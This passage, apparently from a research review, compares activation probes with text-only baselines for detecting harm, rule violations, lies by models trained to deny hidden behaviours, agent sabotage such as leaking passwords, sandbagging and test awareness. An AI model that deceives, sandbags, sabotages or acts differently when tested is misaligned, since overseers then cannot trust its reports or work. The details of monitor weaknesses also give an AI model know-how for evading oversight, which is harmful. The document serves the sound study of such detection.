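A language model is a stronger text-only baseline than any word count. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes on Llama 3.3 70B with language models of several sizes at detecting high-stakes conversations, using six datasets unlike the training data. The probes had a higher AUROC than models with 1 billion parameters and Gemma 3 12B, but Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B itself did better than the probes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

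The labels favoured the readers because GPT-4o had rated every conversation from its text, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped the ones it found ambiguous. The text therefore contained everything needed to reproduce the label, and a large enough reader could come close to a perfect score. A probe could at best match such a reader, so the comparison was really about how much computation each needed, and the probe needed roughly a millionth as much.

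The two methods also made different mistakes. Averaging the probe's score with the score of a 1-billion-parameter reader gave better results than either alone, even though the reader was worse than the probe. After training on some examples of the data it would be used on, the probe beat the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, although that reader had no examples to learn from.

### Written rules

Sadhu and colleagues audited seven public benchmarks for checking a case against a written rule. They judged that a classifier that never saw the rule could solve four of them: OmniCompliance, DynaBench, SafePyramid and AIReg-Bench. In principle, this task should be harder for a classifier that only counts words, because the same facts can comply with one rule and break another.

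| Benchmark | Word counts, without the rule | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 |

The probe is a single direction in the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, from the average activation on rule-breaking texts to the average on compliant ones. It leads on three of the seven benchmarks. On OmniCompliance, which has 20 regulatory domains, its lead shrinks from 0.056 to 0.027 when it is compared with the best of the seven simple references in each domain.

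OmniCompliance originally included the outcome of each case, in phrases such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations". Sadhu and colleagues deleted these phrases and expected the probe to perform worse, but its AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952 because the rest of the description also indicated the label. They suggest that this happens whenever someone writes the text after the label is fixed, or with the label in mind.

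Sadhu and colleagues found that the probe and the TF-IDF classifier transferred equally well to new data on average. They pooled 11 sources, including regulatory cases, chat-safety datasets and questions about professional rules in finance, law and medicine, and tested each detector on a source left out of its training. Both detectors averaged 0.728, compared with 0.557 for random directions put through the same search. Results varied widely by source, with the probe ahead on five and behind on six. The probe scored 0.783 on OmniCompliance against the classifier's 0.523, but 0.549 on legal questions against the classifier's 0.865.

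Sadhu and colleagues attribute the 0.26 lead on OmniCompliance to the deletion of the outcome statements, which they say removed lexical shortcuts. This explanation is hard to accept, because a word-count classifier trained on OmniCompliance itself scores 0.896 after the same deletion. Plenty of shortcuts remain, but a classifier trained on the other ten sources has not learned them. The lead is better read as another case, like the one on Schwarz's matched pairs, of a probe transferring to new data better than a word-count classifier does.

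None of these scores shows that the probe takes account of the rule. Deleting the rule from every OmniCompliance case left the probe's AUROC at 0.955, marginally higher than before, and substituting a rule from another domain gave the same result. To test this directly, Sadhu and colleagues built a set in which every pair of rules is crossed with a pair of cases. For example, one rule might forbid keeping data for more than 90 days and the other forbid deleting it sooner, while one firm keeps its data for 400 days and the other for 30. Each firm breaks one rule and complies with the other, so neither the rule nor the case predicts the label alone. The set has 200 such groups of four:

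| Detector | AUROC | All four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, from the rule, the case or both | 0.500 | 0% |
| Probes trained on earlier data | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed set | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Language model answering in one token | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same language model reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

A lead over word counts cannot come from vocabulary here, so the best probe's lead of 0.17 is evidence that the activations contain information about how the rule applies to the case. But a reasoning model did far better with the same text. This result shows that the task is solvable. It is not a fair measure of the gap, because Sadhu and colleagues tested the model on only 40 of the 200 groups and it used much more computation than the probe.

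### Lies that the model's reasoning gives away

A lie and an honest mistake can look identical in text, a complication that harm and rule-breaking do not have. How well a text reader can detect deception therefore depends on which text it is given.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two activation probes with a classifier on the probabilities of the tested model's answers and with a language model that judges the tested model's written reasoning. One probe came from the safety organisation Apollo Research, which had reported in 2025 that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. The second probe, their own, reads the activations after a follow-up question about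 whether the model lied.

They first tested models prompted to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. On the models they later retrained, the two probes and the probability classifier had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. They then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One, for instance, treats the user as female and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. On these models, the earlier probe and the probability classifier fell to about 0.5, the score for always giving the same answer. The new probe reached 0.65, and the judge of the reasoning reached 0.82.

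The judge had an advantage it would not always have, because Cooney and colleagues tested only models that write in their reasoning that they should deny what they know. They needed proof that each model held the belief it denied, and they looked for it in that reasoning. The judge's score of 0.82 therefore shows that a reader can detect lies a model has written out. A reader given only the denial would have almost no evidence that the model was lying.

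Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested new probes on seven of these models and one of their own, with the reasoning removed. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender. These figures are not directly comparable with the balanced accuracies above, because AUROC needs no threshold. The sample was also favourable, because they kept only the lies that a monitor had confirmed from the reasoning.

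When the text contains no evidence, asking the model is a harder baseline to beat than reading the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". This needs no probe or training, and its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908. The probe is therefore far better than a reader of the denial could be, but on these models it offers little beyond the model's own answer probabilities.

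The weakest result was for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. One model had learned to do badly on mathematics questions in English and to deny it. The probe separated its lies from its honest denials with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model may not hold the belief it was trained to hide, in which case its denials are not lies. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the behaviour in the context. Other explanations are possible because the example also changes the text, but the increase makes it risky to conclude from the 0.63 that the probe failed.

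### Sabotage by agents

An agent that sabotages a task leaves more evidence in its transcript, because a monitor can see the commands it runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors in two simulated workplaces, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the agent's system prompt assigned a hidden task, such as leaking passwords, alongside the user's task. A judge marked the first step towards the hidden task. That step and all later ones counted as positive, and all other steps as negative.

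Each monitor was a language model that read the transcript up to a given step, without the agent's reasoning or system prompt, and rated its suspicion from 0 to 100. The probe worked on the agent's activations after an appended question about whether it had pursued a hidden task. On BashArena, the probe and the monitors scored the same steps, and recall is at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Agent | Text monitor | Monitor's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Monitor's recall | Probe's recall |
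|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.937 | 0.980 | none flagged | 73% |
| | the agent's own model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.924 | 0.972 | none flagged | 66% |
| | the agent's own model | 0.866 | 0.972 | none flagged | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |
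| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.957 | 0.991 | none flagged | 92% |
| | the agent's own model | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

The probe wins every comparison, but its AUROC is only 0.004 to 0.013 above that of the best monitor for each agent. The gaps in recall are much larger, partly because of how the monitors score steps. With GPT-6.1 Sol, between 4.6% and 11.9% of the innocent steps received the maximum score of 100, including those where its provider blocked the request, which counted as 100. No threshold can therefore flag any step while keeping false positives below 1%. This is a drawback for anyone using the monitor as it is, but a finer scale might reduce it.

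On SHADE-Arena, the result depended on the permitted false-alarm rate. At 1%, the best probe was well ahead on two of the three agents, while GPT-6.1 Sol was marginally ahead on Kimi K3 (65.1% against 64.5%). At 5%, the best probe led only on Qwen3.5-397B (94% recall against 77% for the best commercial monitor). Claude Haiku 5.5 caught more on Nemotron-3 Ultra (89% against 79%), and GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more on Kimi K3 (92% against 89%). The paper's conclusion that probes outperformed every text monitor therefore holds for BashArena but is too strong for SHADE-Arena.

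How refusals are scored also affects the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor, refused to assess about half of Qwen3.5-397B's sabotage steps, apparently because they resembled cyberattacks, but only about 5% of its innocent steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored each refusal as maximum suspicion, so refusals helped the monitor detect sabotage. If they had counted refused steps as unflagged, the monitor's AUROC would have been no better than chance.

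The probe may also have had information that the monitors lacked. The agent's system prompt contained the instruction to sabotage, which its activations could reflect. The labels limit this advantage, because steps from the same runs before the sabotage began counted as negative. Still, the probe's lead might be smaller for a model that decided to sabotage a task by itself, with no such instruction in its context.

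### Test awareness

Probes for test awareness usually learn to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes such probes on an 80-layer model and compares them with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. These comparisons can reveal only whether a probe relies on those cues, so a probe might beat both rules and still be detecting another surface feature of benchmarks, such as lettered answer options.

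Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by varying layout and purpose separately. The benchmark questions came from three standard tests (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and the chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real user conversations. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote some of the chats in benchmark layout, and the opening lines of dialogues from a fourth test, MuTual, served as test prompts in a casual style. Devbunova matched the lengths of the 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 chats, and trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of prompts classified as tests, and its second row is a rule that calls everything in benchmark layout a test:

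| | Benchmark question | Casual test prompt | Casual user request | User request in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Layout rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Probe trained on the first and third groups | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual training method produces a probe that behaves almost exactly like the layout rule. With the four groups weighted equally, the rule has a balanced accuracy of 50% and the probe 51%. Tone did not have the same effect as layout. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user requests in an academic style but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. An early version of the experiment understated the problem because some rewritten requests accidentally included an answer field. Removing these fields raised the false positive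 rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

Devbunova does not conclude that the model lacks test awareness. The experiment used one fairly small model and only linear probes, so other models or more flexible probes might give a different result. The probe trained on all four groups did much better, with about 98% balanced accuracy. Devbunova takes this as a sign that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt once layout no longer predicts it.

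That reading may give the retrained probe too much credit. Its real-use prompts all came from ShareGPT and its test prompts all came from elsewhere, so it could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's topics. The casual test prompts are also the first lines of everyday dialogues, with little to mark them as tests. A word-count classifier trained on the same four groups would show whether the probe had learned more than the source of each prompt.

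Probes do worse when the label depends on what the model does rather than on where the prompt came from. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports results for ten probes used to predict, before the model began to reason, whether it would emit a particular marker. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, and on two of them its interval included chance. Four directions derived from contrasting sets of prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these scored 0.931 on BBH, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have greatly overstated its performance.

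### Truth, places and user attributes

Probes for what a model represents about the world face the same difficulty. Garg fitted text references to the inputs of several well-known published probes, including one for a model that plays the board game Othello. For the language-model probes, the references used only short strings of words or characters, and the results differed sharply from one claim to another.

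The text alone explained most of the probes' score for user attributes such as age and gender. The best probes on Llama-2-Chat only matched a word-based classifier. The classifier did just as well when given only the user's messages, so it did not depend on the model's replies. Its accuracy fell from at least 0.92 to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained it on conversations with a different model, GPT-3.5.

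These role-played conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so a probe can add almost nothing to what a reader gets from the text. The tie therefore leaves open whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users' attributes, and this dataset cannot settle that question.

The claim about geography held up better. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to read the coordinates of named places from Llama 2. A place's name partly indicates its location because the spelling often reflects the local language. Garg's reference used strings of two to four letters and reached an *R*² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes explained 63% to 77% of the remaining variance. A probe of world places at the top of that range would have an *R*² of 0.91.

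For places within New York City, the text reference scored only 0.33, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The published probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter one, which is within that interval. Many of the names contain a borough or a street number, and the probes may have used nothing else. These scores are therefore no evidence that Llama 2's activations contain a map of New York, although the activations do contain a map of the world that goes beyond spelling.

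Whether a truth probe beats a reader of the text alone depends on whether the probe has to transfer. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on several subjects. Within most of their datasets, the wording hardly predicted the label. The exceptions were the two datasets of statements comparing numbers, where the text reference scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The numbers in those statements usually predict the label, so a high score within either dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

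A probe trained on one subject and tested on another cannot rely on the wording of the first. After training on the two sets of number comparisons, Garg's text reference scored 0.49 on statements about the Spanish translations of English words, while the published probes reached 0.97. After training on statements about cities and their negations, it scored 0.50 on negated translations, while the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.99. These are among the largest leads over a text reference in any of these studies. A language model that knows Spanish could check the translations directly, so the results do not show that the probes would beat a capable observer. But the claim was only that Llama 2 represents whether a statement is true, and the word-based reference rules out the most obvious rival explanation, that the probes rely on wording.

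## Do probes for a model's own correctness beat an outside observer?

Probes for a model's own correctness usually don't beat an outside observer by much. A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly does about as well on a different model's activations, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions where two models disagree, a probe on the answering model has a small advantage, but researchers found no advantage in mathematics. Predictions based on the answer's length, its form or the model's own output probabilities often do nearly as well as the probe.

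### Why correctness is a special case

A reader who understands a request can judge whether it is harmful without knowing which model receives it, but whether a question is answered correctly depends on the model. One model may recall who wrote an obscure novel while another, given the same question, may not. The answering model's activations might therefore contain information about whether its recall succeeded, which nobody could get from the question alone.

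But an outside observer can also see much of what predicts an error. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, distinguish information about the question from information about the model. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe that detects only the subject will predict the model's errors well. The form of the question matters too, since guessing between two options succeeds half the time. Some question sets also list only one of several right answers, so a probe can learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys.

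Seo and colleagues take a detector's full score and subtract the score achieved using only information about the question. The difference approximates the contribution of information about the model, since the two kinds of information can overlap. They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on the question. An observer that also sees the answer has a further advantage, because it may be able to detect that the answer is wrong.

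### Response length

The simplest reference for a correctness detector is the length of the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates several detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three standard sets, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three sets:

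| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore (uses activations) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank (uses activations) | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths among sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer was under the model's output probabilities, and semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Effective rank scored less than 0.01 above the length of a single answer on both models. EigenScore scored 0.076 above that baseline on Llama but only 0.001 above it on Mistral, and its correlations with length were 0.83 and 0.89.

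No single length rule beat EigenScore on both models, though. Two of the three rules also need extra sampled answers, so they take more compute than they appear to. These detectors need no labelled examples, so the comparison does not show how a trained probe would do against length.

The labels in earlier studies made the detectors look better. Researchers often counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. Answers longer than 100 tokens were consistently marked wrong whether or not they were true, so a detector of long answers appeared to detect errors. On Mistral's answers to one question set, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with the judge's labels.

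Length is a weaker reference for other kinds of text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests it on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses written from supplied documents, with unsupported claims labeled. Length had an AUROC of 0.712 for answers to questions, but 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for text written from structured data.

### What the written answer gives away

Other visible features can predict correctness better than length alone. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When they labelled answers by keywords, the features scored 0.870 on new data and the probe scored 0.856. When two language models judged the answers of a 4-billion-parameter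 model, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under a strict standard, and 0.970 and 0.837 under a lenient one. Adding the activations to the features did not improve the results.

The outside observer did better because these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is visible in the text. Even before the model began its answer, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new data. The result may not carry over to models that write complete but false sentences. On longer reasoning, the confidence probe of Subhnil and colleagues beat its text reference, but by less than their planned margin.

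Activations look better in some of the results in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026). Four of the six question sets it examines put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple measure of word similarity between the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, the similarity measure performed at chance, while trained probes averaged about 0.88 across twelve models.

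The text reference in that comparison is a single similarity score, and a classifier fitted to the answers might have done much better. The paper also lists the same 250 correct and 250 incorrect answers for all twelve models, so the probes were probably tested on stored answers rather than the probed model's own, which would make them outside observers too.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested an outside observer by giving a response to a model that had not written it and training a probe on that model's activations. On RAGTruth, probes on four different observers scored between 0.879 and 0.894 over responses by six models. A text classifier fine-tuned for the task scored 0.864, and the same observers scored only 0.418 to 0.728 when asked directly. Rathmayr and colleagues did not run probes under the same conditions on the models that wrote the responses, so those probes might still have scored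 higher. There is little reason to expect this, because the label depends only on whether the documents support the response.

Training data seems to matter a lot. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that all 22 of their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on 500 RAGTruth responses. Their trained probes learned from about 400 examples, compared with 15,090 for the grounding probes.

### The model's own output margin

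In a second experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked the model to answer YES or NO to whether a given conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. A one-word answer leaves no fragments or formatting for a classifier to use. Qwen3 0.6B answered YES every time, so it was right exactly when the conclusion was valid, and its answers contained no information about which ones were right.

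The natural reference is the output margin, the model's score for YES minus its score for NO just before it answers. Calculating it requires the model's output scores, but no training or activations from earlier layers.

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

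On the smallest model, the margin favoured YES in every trial, but by more when the conclusion was valid. Fitting a single threshold on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of what the probe detected was therefore already present in the output. The probe still led by 0.076 on the smallest model (interval 0.057 to 0.096), but by only 0.008 on the largest.

The margin of an outside model, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), scored 0.963, almost exactly the same as the probe on Qwen3 0.6B. Whether a conclusion follows depends only on the text, so a more capable model can work it out without access to the smaller one.

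Some of the probe's score also came from the conclusions alone. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.817, because a negated sentence is often implausible on its own. To eliminate such cues, Villuri and colleagues gave the model a list of moves on a grid and had it judge a claim about the final position. The claim alone gives no clue to whether it is true, and a probe given only the claim scored 0.500. On short lists, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a larger lead for the probe than on the logic problems. On longer lists, which the model could hardly follow, the margin fell to 0.538 and the probe to 0.581.

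### Another model as the observer

The most direct test is to have a model and an outside model both predict whether the first will be correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from a question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time.

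Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate as either model. Their tie is therefore little evidence about which one has more information about Llama's correctness.

The version in which the predictor also sees Llama's answer is more informative. In that version, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly. They also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on a single model's record, which suggests that much of what predicts correctness is common to many models.

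Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this common difficulty could hide knowledge that a model has only about itself. They compared two kinds of probe, which work as follows when the model of interest is Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Llama answers each question, and the answer receives a label of correct or incorrect.
2. One probe learns to predict that label from Llama's activations at the end of the question, before any answer.
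3. Another probe learns to predict the same label, Llama's correctness, from the activations that another model such as Gemma 2 9B computes for the same question.
4. The gap is the first probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe.

On the full test sets, the gap was close to zero. For factual questions, it ranged from −0.014 to +0.021 across four models, and only Gemma's own probes had a significant lead. Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting other models' correctness, so its lead probably reflects better representations of the questions in general.

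The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma could therefore predict Llama's success by detecting whether Gemma would succeed. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on all questions. If they had trained only on the disagreements, the probe on Gemma could have learned to detect whether Gemma would succeed and predict the opposite for Llama.

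The table gives the gap on these questions, averaged over layers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and a positive number means that the model's own activations did better:

| Model whose correctness is predicted | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
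| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The advantage on facts is consistent but too small to make a useful detector. Ashuach and colleagues also report each gap as a skill score, which is the gap as a share of the largest possible gain over the outside probe. Gemma's gap of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that gain, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50, no better than a constant, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same calculation puts Gemma's own probe at only about 0.56 even at the best layer, compared with roughly 0.78 on the full TriviaQA test set.

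The test also handicaps the outside probe. On these questions, one model's success is the other's failure, so anything the probe has learned about its own model's success makes its predictions worse. This may account for part of the gap. It could not happen if the activations contained only information about the question, so the result is still evidence that they contain something specific to each model, but it is a poor measure of how much.

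In mathematics, the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. On the grade-school problems in GSM1K, outside probes led by 0.090 to 0.145 at the best layer for the three smaller models, and only Qwen3 32B's own probe was slightly ahead. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect, whereas recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored. The layer-by-layer results on factual questions fit this explanation. The advantage of a model's own probe was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, where other research places factual recall. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not alter the activations to test the explanation.

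Written explanations offer some further support for self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a predictor anticipates a model's behaviour better after reading the model's own explanation of one of its answers than after reading an explanation by a model from another family that gave the same answer. This held for every family tested. The experiment covers behaviour in general and uses no activations, so it does not conflict with the null result in mathematics.

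### Confidence that shifts with irrelevant details

A model's uncertainty is also an obvious reference when the label concerns its confidence. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote four versions of each physics problem, differing only in a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They called a problem "sensitive" if changing the detail cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more, even if the model still answered every version correctly.

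This label depends partly on the model and partly on the problem. Qwen2.5 7B was sensitive on 70 of 140 problems and Llama 3.1 8B on 32. Both were sensitive on 25 of the problems, whereas we would expect an overlap of 16 if the two models' sensitivities were unrelated.

Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt and compared it with several references on 135 of the problems:

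| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to judge the problem | 0.480 |
| Word-based classifier | 0.651 |
| Nine measures of the prompt and output combined | 0.705 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities, fitted to the labels | 0.727 |
| Probe for sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Probe for correctness | 0.766 |

The probe outperforms a baseline that uses the words of the prompt by 0.109. Its lead over entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, is only 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to +0.141. That interval is too wide to establish either a tie or an advantage, and it doesn't account for choosing the best of 28 layers, which favours the probe. Entropy identified 36% of the sensitive problems and the probe 29% when each method could raise false alarms on 10% of the stable ones.

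The correctness probe did as well as the sensitivity probe despite being trained on a different label, so both may largely detect hard problems. But when Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that the correctness probe could explain, the AUROC fell only to 0.738, so difficulty as measured by the correctness probe does not account for most of the signal.

### What activations add to a strong baseline

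Activations can add information to a reference even when a probe does no better than that reference, as conditional probing showed for parts of speech. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations add when detecting errors on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the official identifier of a weakness or attack technique, and a response counted as an error if it contained an identifier that does not exist. The other was a multiple-choice test.

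Their baseline combines five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers. They fitted a classifier to each kind and a further classifier to the five resulting scores. Then they added the score of a probe as a sixth input and measured the improvement. For multiple choice, the table uses the version whose baseline includes the model's full response:

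| Task and model | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.0277 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.0387 | 17% |

The probe's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to the baseline. The probe scored much higher on recall than on multiple choice, but it added almost nothing to the baseline's AUROC on recall. The two tasks are nearly equal on the skill score in the last column, which uses the baseline as its reference. The gains on recall were tiny mostly because the baseline left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifiers in the response were enough for an AUROC of 0.983. The training and test sets shared some identifiers,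 so a classifier could partly memorise which ones are fake.

The gain also depends on how much of the model's answer the baseline includes. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, the probe appeared to add 0.0596. Including the explanation reduced this to 0.0387 (interval 0.0264 to 0.0515). The kind of probe matters too. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, a small neural network used in place of the linear probe added only 0.0045, with an interval that includes zero.

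The baseline is a word-based classifier, which cannot identify the right option, and it has no access to a second model that can answer cybersecurity questions. The answering model's activations may carry some information about which option is right, but the output of any other model that can answer such questions would too. The gain on multiple choice therefore shows that activations add information to the model's visible output, but not that they contain anything an informed observer would lack.

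### Descriptions of activations in words

Some methods replace the probe with a "verbaliser", a language model that takes in a target model's activations and answers questions about them in sentences. Researchers hope to learn what knowledge the target contains or what it is computing, but the answers may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods against a simple baseline. They gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the text the target model had read, without the activations, and asked it the same questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

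| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT (verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (no such training) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Reading the text did as well as LIT on average and far better than Patchscopes, even though Patchscopes gave one answer per layer and was scored as correct if any of them was correct. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This roughly matched LIT on most of the six tasks. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge.

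One experiment tested whether verbalisers can report something that only the target knows, using a target trained on biographies of invented people. When each person's country and tastes matched what the name suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When these attributes were shuffled among the people, it was right 3% of the time. When the attributes were invented too, both methods scored zero, although the target had learned the facts. This last test is harsh because the verbaliser would have to produce words it had never seen, but that difficulty doesn't explain the 3%, since the shuffled attributes were ordinary words.

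In the reverse experiment, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained the verbaliser on invented people and gave it activations from a target that had never encountered them. LIT still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Those facts could not have come from the target, so anyone who trusted the descriptions would have wrongly credited the target with knowing them.

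These experiments tested two methods on models with about 8 billion parameters, and a better verbaliser might report more of the information encoded in the target. Testing that requires questions that can't be answered from the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) uses one such task to study a newer kind of verbaliser. The verbaliser has to name a secret word that was fine-tuned into the target but never appears in its outputs, so someone reading those outputs could only guess.

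## What does failing to beat the reference show about the model's representations?

If a detector fails to beat its reference, its score on that data is no evidence that it reads the state. We can conclude much less from the failure about whether the model represents the state. The probe may be too simple, applied to the wrong part of the model or trained on too few examples, and on some data no detector could beat the reference. A failure is evidence that the model doesn't represent the state only if the same test would probably have detected the state had it been there.

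### From a tie to a claim about the model

Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probe tied on average with a word-based classifier, so there is no reason to credit the probe's average performance to anything but vocabulary. But this conclusion applies only to the probe, reference and data they used. A different probe, or the same probe on different data, might have beaten the classifier.

A probe's failure to beat the reference is stronger evidence that the model doesn't represent the state when the test has more power. Power is the chance that the probe would beat the reference if the model did represent the state. Suppose the probe has a 5% chance of appearing to beat the reference if the model doesn't represent the state, and we initially think the model is equally likely to represent it or not. If the power is 80%, a failure raises the probability that the model doesn't represent the state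 from 50% to 83%. If the power is 10%, a failure raises that probability to only 51%. Researchers rarely know the power of a probing experiment, and it can be low.

### A probe that is too simple

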